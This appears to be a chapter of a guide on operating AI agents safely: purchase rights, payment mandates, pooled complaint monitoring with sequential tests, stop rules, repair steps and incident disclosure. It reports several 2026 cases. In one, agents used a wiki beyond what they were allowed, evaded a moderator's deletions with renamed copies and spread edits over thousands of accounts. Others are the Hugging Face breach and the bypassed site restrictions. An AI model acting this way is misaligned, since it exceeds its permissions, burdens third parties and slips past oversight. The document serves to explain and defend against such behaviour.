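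European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 traders must provide an online function for doing so. But the right covers only people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession, so the firm can't use it to return trial components. The right also excludes goods made to the consumer's specifications, as well as hotel rooms, hired cars and leisure activities booked for a particular date. A person whose agent books four hotels therefore depends on each hotel's cancellation terms. The agent should read those terms before booking and record the deadline for cancelling free of charge.

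### Recording what the owner authorised

Payment companies have begun to record what a user allowed an agent to buy. In September 2025 Google and more than 60 other organizations announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed records called *mandates*. When the user is absent, an intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. When the user is present, a cart mandate records their approval of specific items at a specific price. The same year, Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes in which an agent pays with a substitute card number that has limits on its use.

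These records make it easier to determine whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but they generally don't release the firm from a purchase that followed those instructions. If Andon Labs had signed a mandate to buy supplies for the café, an order for 6,000 napkins could have complied with it.

If the owner signs an instruction to buy one component, 12 parallel branches could each use it with a different seller. The payment system therefore has to count how often the branches have used the instruction, as well as check each purchase against it. A simpler safeguard is to follow Project Vend and give the branches no means of payment, so that every order must go through the one process that holds the firm's card.

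## Monitoring, stopping and repairing

Sending every order through one process lets the firm refuse a bad purchase. It doesn't help with harm that appears later, such as a complaint about an email that looked fine when the owner approved it. The firm has to notice such signs early enough to stop actions that are still under way.

### Pooling signals from all branches

Suppose the firm gives 20 helper agents ten shops each and tells every helper to stop if it receives two complaints. Complaints include spam reports and any reply that objects to the email. Twelve helpers receive one complaint each and eight receive none. No helper stops, although 12 of the 200 shops, or 6%, have complained.

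If the firm accepts a complaint rate of 2%, then at that rate a helper that sends ten emails has an 18% chance of receiving at least one complaint, so one complaint is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Across all 200 emails, the firm would expect only four complaints, and the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 1,300. Together, the 12 complaints were strong evidence of a problem, but they were spread over 12 inboxes.

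The firm needs a single count of complaints from every channel, including the phone and the website's contact form, and should also group them by possible cause. If nine of the 12 complaints came from the 40 shops that received one version of the email, the rate is 22.5% for that version and about 2% for the rest, so the firm can drop that version and keep the others.

The count should leave out emails sent too recently to have drawn a complaint. If 80 of the 200 went out this morning and most complaints take a day or two, all 12 complaints probably come from the other 120, and the rate is 10%.

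### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless mailings, provided that the firm runs it once, on a sample size it chose beforehand. If the firm checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result, each check is another chance for a false alarm. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the effect in 1969 for evenly spaced checks on normally distributed measurements:

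| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

An unlimited number of checks will eventually produce a false alarm. A human analyst might check once a week, but an agent can repeat the test after every email with almost no effort.

In the price test, this error would make a price that did well by chance look like the best one, and later visitors would pay it. In complaint monitoring, it would pause a harmless mailing. One such pause does little damage, but after three false alarms the owner may ignore a real one.

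If the firm knows how many times it will check, it can make each check stricter. With five evenly spaced checks at about the 1.6% significance level, the overall chance of a false alarm stays near 5%. This method doesn't suit a firm that wants to check whenever a complaint arrives.

### A test that stays valid at every check

Abraham Wald developed sequential tests during the Second World War, partly to reduce the number of items that inspectors had to test. A simple version keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose the firm accepts a complaint rate of 2% and wants to detect a rate of 6%. For each email, it multiplies the score by how much likelier the result is at 6% than at 2%:

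- a complaint multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02 = 3;
- no complaint multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96.

The firm stops the mailing if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1, so the average score stays at 1. If more than one harmless mailing in 20 reached a score of 20, the average would exceed 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the firm checks.

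Now suppose the firm sends its 200 emails in batches of 50, waits for the results each time, and receives three complaints per batch.

| Emails sent | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 6 | 14.5 |
| 150 | 9 | 55 |
| 200 | 12 | 210 |

The score passes 20 after the third batch, so the firm stops before emailing the last 50 shops. An ordinary test would have been significant after 100 emails, but the sequential test requires more evidence because it accounts for every earlier and later check.

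The firm can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms. If it sets the stopping score at 10 instead, it halts after 100 emails, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. That is a reasonable choice when a false alarm only pauses the work for a day and a missed problem wastes other people's time.

The guarantee assumes that each email has at most a 2% chance of drawing a complaint, whatever happened before. The guarantee fails if shopkeepers in one trade group discuss the email and complain together, but the firm would probably want to pause then anyway. A low score doesn't prove that the emails are safe, since many people who object never complain.

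### Stopping rules and how closely to monitor

For some harms, a single case is enough reason to stop. The firm should decide which harms these are before it starts the search, because it may be reluctant to stop once the search is under way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks after a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff had decided that the evaluation could continue.

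Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a scheme in 2025 for deciding how closely to watch an agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* matches monitoring to three factors:

- *Stakes* are how serious a failure could be. Communications that could create legal liability are high-stakes, while writing a CV is low-stakes.
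- *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct a failure. The scheme classes payments and sent messages as irreversible.
- *Affordances* are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

The case for automatic checks that can halt the agent or call in a person is stronger when the stakes are higher and the failure is harder to undo. Because no check catches everything, the scheme places checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions. Monitoring sometimes costs as much as running the agent, so the firm should concentrate it on actions that affect other people.

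The three factors leave out the number of agents. One edit to a public wiki is low-stakes and easy to reverse, but several thousand edits can keep its moderator busy for days. The scheme also lists scheduling as low-stakes, which is right for one meeting but not for 100 agents that each book four restaurant tables. The firm should rate the whole batch instead of each action separately.

Its rules might look like this:

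| Signal | What stops |
|---|---|
| The complaint score reaches 10 | All enquiry emails |
| One false price or promise in a sent email | All emails based on the same product sheet |
| One report of injury, threats or fraud | Every branch |
| A second message to someone who hasn't replied | All outgoing messages |
| Orders reach £4,800 | New orders |
| The log records nothing for ten minutes | Every branch |

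The last rule is necessary because a monitor shows no complaints both when it is broken and when the mailing is harmless. Each rule should also name the person who may restart the work and require that person to identify the cause first. The rules would do little to constrain the agent if it could restart itself or raise its own limits.

### Staged release and a complete stop

*Staged release* means exposing a few people first, as in a pilot, and widening the group only if monitoring detects no problems. The firm might show its test prices to 200 visitors, then 1,000, then 3,000, and then everyone else. Each stage should last longer than a typical complaint takes to arrive. The test should stay at its current size until someone reviews the results.

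Stopping the agents does not necessarily stop actions they have already started. Suppose they have queued 200 emails to send at 20 a minute, and the owner presses stop after three minutes. If the stop ends only the agents' processes, the other 140 emails still go out. The same can happen with retries, messages scheduled through an outside email service, and orders that a supplier has accepted but not yet packed.

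The firm should therefore cut off the agents' outside access first. It blocks the email account and the card, holds every queue, and sets the website price back to £24. Then it stops the agents, including any helpers they have created, and preserves the logs. Giving each branch permission to act for only five minutes at a time is a useful safeguard, because a branch that has lost contact with the firm then stops without needing an instruction.

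A stop that blocks everything also blocks the messages that limit the damage. During a halt, a person at the firm should still be able to cancel orders before suppliers pack them and record shopkeepers' requests for no further contact. The firm can test the stop on its copy of the system by filling a queue with dummy emails and counting how many are sent after someone presses stop.

### The DseWiki incident

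The people affected by a search usually can't stop it, although its owner can. DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the wiki to Graz, Austria, though news reports mostly called it a German site.

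In spring 2026, OpenAI agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking up facts online. OpenAI meant them to read the web, not write to it. They nevertheless began to post on the wiki, mostly to pass each other answers and links before their time ran out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives much of this timeline from the report that exposed them:

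| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts deleting |
| 16 to 22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits |
| 19 June | An agent warns others about the deletions |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appear |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1 to 2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on another topic |
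| 4 September | Researchers and Reuters make the incident public |

The agents made roughly 17,000 posts there in under six weeks and about 1,000 more on other sites. In the busiest week, they made an edit about every 47 seconds, day and night.

The moderator had to clean up without knowing who was responsible, and the deletions led to more work. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents created backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". At ten seconds per edit, undoing 17,000 edits would take 47 hours. Meanwhile, the wiki's other users would have found its list of recent changes full of notes about American wage statistics.

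The agents used more than 3,700 names and averaged fewer than five posts per name, so anyone who judged each account separately would have seen thousands of light users. Counting edits by network would have shown one large source, because 98.5% of them came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI was better placed than the moderator to make such a count. Its agents had no reason to edit any website, so it could have set a rule to stop them after a single edit.

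Someone at OpenAI seems to have intervened in June. Visitors from its network browsed the wiki as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. This evidence is circumstantial, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The last burst of edits, in July, suggests that the intervention didn't reach every agent that could edit the wiki.

The moderator discovered the edits first, but four researchers worked out what they were. Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, were looking for traces of unauthorized agents when they found the wiki in late August. They rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. The public learned of the incident 103 days after the agents' first edit to the wiki and 75 days after OpenAI's network first appeared in its records.

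In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said that claims its lawyers had discouraged an investigation were false.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's explanation in full. The company said it had treated *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, largely as a research question, and that it considered the incident similar to behaviour it had already described in research publications. Those publications did not help a moderator who needed to know where the edits came from and whom to ask to stop them, even if the models' behaviour was similar.

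### "Agent spam" and notices to third parties

Researchers soon found other affected sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents had edited almost 30 times. The agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries in a public log. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more affected sites.

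In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported edits and millions of requests that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the affected operator discovered the activity, not OpenAI. The volume of activity was a poor guide to who needed help. The chemistry wiki's edits would be only 0.2% of the 18,000 posts in the researchers' report, but they mattered to the teacher who had to remove them.

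In September, OpenAI published results from a review of its agents' past activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* treats security breaches as only one way that misaligned models can affect others. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarizes another, "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's sites, which may alter information there and require cleanup. The term is useful because it covers a burden on others that a security team might not count as an incident.

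OpenAI had notified dozens of parties by then and said it would notify others as it found more cases. It gave priority to sites whose security controls its models might have bypassed, services they might have slowed or blocked, and sites they had otherwise harmed. It also found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites at unlisted links. It had most of the images removed and was working on the rest.

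Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. Not all of them had suffered a breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. Some notices came late. An agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, but the authorities didn't hear of it until September. Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) covers a separate disclosure about several American government sites.

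Reconstructing side effects afterwards can be expensive. The review covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses roughly 7,000 graphics processors, at more than $500,000 a day, or $15 million over 30 days. AI systems pick out possible cases, and people then examine the evidence. This is probably the only practical way to search so much material, but people never see the cases that the software misses. Checking a random sample of the rejected records would give some idea of how many there are.

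A small firm can avoid most of this expense if it has kept a separate record of outside actions, which also helps prevent duplicates. For 200 emails, 12 orders and the price changes, that record would fit on a few pages.

### Repair, step by step

Suppose someone changed the product sheet during the mailing, and the firm learns that some emails quoted a wholesale price of £12 instead of £15. The firm can repair the damage in five steps.

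1. **Halt.** The firm stops every email that uses the product sheet, including those in the queue. If it began by listing the errors, the list would grow while it worked.
2. **List what was done.** The log shows that 150 emails went out, 40 of them with the wrong price. Someone should copy the log before any clean-up, because tidying can destroy evidence. The researchers could reconstruct the DseWiki posts only because the wiki had kept its edit history.
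3. **Tell those affected.** The firm writes to the 40 shops, not to all 150. This spares the other 110 shops more than three and a half hours of reading. The notice gives the right price, admits that an agent made the error, and names a person who can answer questions.
4. **Undo or compensate.** Five shops have each ordered 20 units at £12. Honouring that price costs the firm 5 × 20 × £3 = £300. It could instead ask them to pay £15 or cancel, but a shop that has already advertised the product would lose more than £3 a unit.
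5. **Publish.** The firm describes the error and its cause without naming the shops. A short note to the trade association would be enough for a mistake of this size.

The firm usually sends notices before compensating for an error because it doesn't know what the error has led to. A shop may be about to print a catalogue, and only the shop can say what would put things right. The firm should make an exception when it can undo something at once without affecting anybody's plans. For example, it should correct a wrong price on its own website before drafting a letter.

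If the log doesn't show whether an email went out, the person in charge should decide whether that shop needs a correction. Sending one correction to a shop that has asked for no further contact may be justified if the shop could lose money by relying on the wrong price, but an apology alone doesn't justify another email.

### Official guidance and reporting duties

Advice from American agencies supports parts of this sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its general guide to security incidents in 2025. In January 2026 it asked developers how they secure AI agents, including how well they can undo unwanted actions. That year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in allied countries published joint guidance on agents. It recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk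 tasks, and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

This advice is voluntary for private companies. Security guidance also mainly helps an organization protect its own systems, so a firm that follows it should also protect the people its agents contact.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Act's article on these models requires only that providers report "without undue delay", and the deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

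The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Thousands of edits to a quiet wiki don't clearly meet that definition. The Commission nevertheless confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but didn't say when the report arrived.

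The small firm didn't develop the model, so this duty doesn't apply to it. But if its agent exposed the customer database, the General Data Protection Regulation would generally require the firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the firm would also have to tell the people affected.

### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

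Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but defines the term mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk.

On 5 September, OpenAI promised its own framework for reporting misalignment, and by 17 September it had published one with six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which agents told to use only local files shared those files by uploading them to public websites. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

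A voluntary framework can start quickly and cover behaviour that no legislator foresaw. OpenAI started its framework in less than two weeks. Several of the six reports describe events that harmed nobody outside the company, which a law based on harm would probably miss. OpenAI points out that the industry has no agreed standard for such reports, and says it wants to develop one with regulators and other companies.

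But the company still decides what to disclose. After the July intrusion, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues for expanding the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident no matter which company causes it.

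The wiki incident supports Johnston's argument, because OpenAI judged that it had already disclosed enough, and outsiders had to discover the rest. A developer that must report can still misjudge a case, but it can't treat reporting as optional. The harder problem is setting the threshold. If every stray edit required a report, regulators would receive thousands and might overlook the serious ones. A rule could instead require a report when the total effect on one site, or across all sites, passes a set limit.

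A strict duty to inform regulators wouldn't have been enough for the moderator. The EU received a report, but the public account of the incident came from four researchers and a news agency. Developers should therefore also have to tell the affected site directly, with a much lower threshold than for a public report. On 21 June, it would have taken a few minutes to write: "These are our agents, we are stopping them, and we will help remove the pages."
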